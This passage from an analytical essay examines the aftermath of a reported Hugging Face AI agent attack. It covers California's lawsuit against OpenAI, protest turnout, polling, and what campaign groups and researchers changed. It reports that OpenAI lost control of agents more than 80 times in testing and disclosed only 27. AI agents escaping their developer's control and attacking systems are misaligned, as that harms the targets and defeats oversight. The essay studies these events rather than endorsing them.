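On November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's admission, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He accused it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. His office began investigating after the attack, which he now calls "entirely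 foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

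The state also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled. A court order could matter much more than the fine, but it would bind only OpenAI, and Bonta did not ask for a general halt.

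### Protest turnout and polls

Opposition to AI was growing before the public knew about the attack. The conservative group Humans First coordinated 142 protests against data centers in 42 states on July 18. Nobody could have organized so many events in the two days since Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI's admission came three days after the protests. Most of the protesters' concerns were local, such as electricity bills, noise and water.

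Protests about the dangers of AI itself were much smaller. The London march in February and the San Francisco march in March each drew a few hundred people at most. PauseAI's London rally on November 21 drew around 1,000, at least double the February turnout there. But Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group with long experience of large protests, was involved in November, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

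That is too little to show that the movement grew faster than before. A comparison would need several counts from before July and several from after, made the same way in the same city. Marches on November 14 and another London protest on December 5 add to the number of events, which is a sign of energy, but more events do not necessarily mean more people. The October walkout is even harder to measure, because nobody can count people who stay away from work.

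Polls show no clear jump either. In a survey published in June, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and in an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of American adults said it was developing too fast. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a change of less than about four points could be due to chance, and differences in wording could hide a small shift. But the most widely reported AI incident so far did not produce a large change on this question.

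One explanation is that most people had already made up their minds. The attack may also have made the issue more important to people without changing their opinions, which a question about speed would not detect. That would be more useful to campaigners than a change of opinion.

### What would probably have happened without the groups

Even without campaign groups, OpenAI would almost certainly have paused some training, because it had lost control of its own systems and its staff had to find out why. The attorneys general would probably still have sent their letter, which links to Reuters, the BBC, a technology news site, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not to any campaign group. Bonta relied on his own office's investigation and on what OpenAI had disclosed. Officials with legal powers already had the news coverage and the statute they needed to act.

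Sanders had been campaigning on AI before July and would very likely have spoken up even without the groups. They may have had more influence on what he proposed than on whether he spoke. Pause groups and their allies had demanded a ban on superintelligence for years, and a senator who had never heard of it would probably have asked for something closer to ordinary safety regulation.

"Pacing the Frontier" would have been harder to organize without outside groups, because rival companies needed someone neutral to bring them together and two nonprofits were available. Executives as powerful as the signatories could have found another organizer, though perhaps not in time to publish a week after OpenAI's admission. The groups' long-term influence is impossible to measure. Many of the employees who signed work on safety and had spent years reading arguments first made outside the companies.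 Astral Codex Ten congratulated Yudkowsky, but accepts that nobody can know whether a slowdown would have become respectable without him.

Researchers made the clearest contribution. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating and produced a 91-page report. Their findings revived a story that had been fading. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but it would have had nobody suitable to invite at short notice if no organizations had already employed such people.

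The groups' work might have made the most difference in Congress, which by early December had passed neither of the two main bills that followed the attack. ControlAI and FLI had helped show support for the Kill Switch Act, and Public Citizen had assembled a broad coalition in ten days. A stronger campaign might have won a committee vote. But the companies' own employees, backed by two chief executives, had asked only for tools to slow AI down later, so legislators who wanted to wait could say that even the worried insiders were not asking for a halt.
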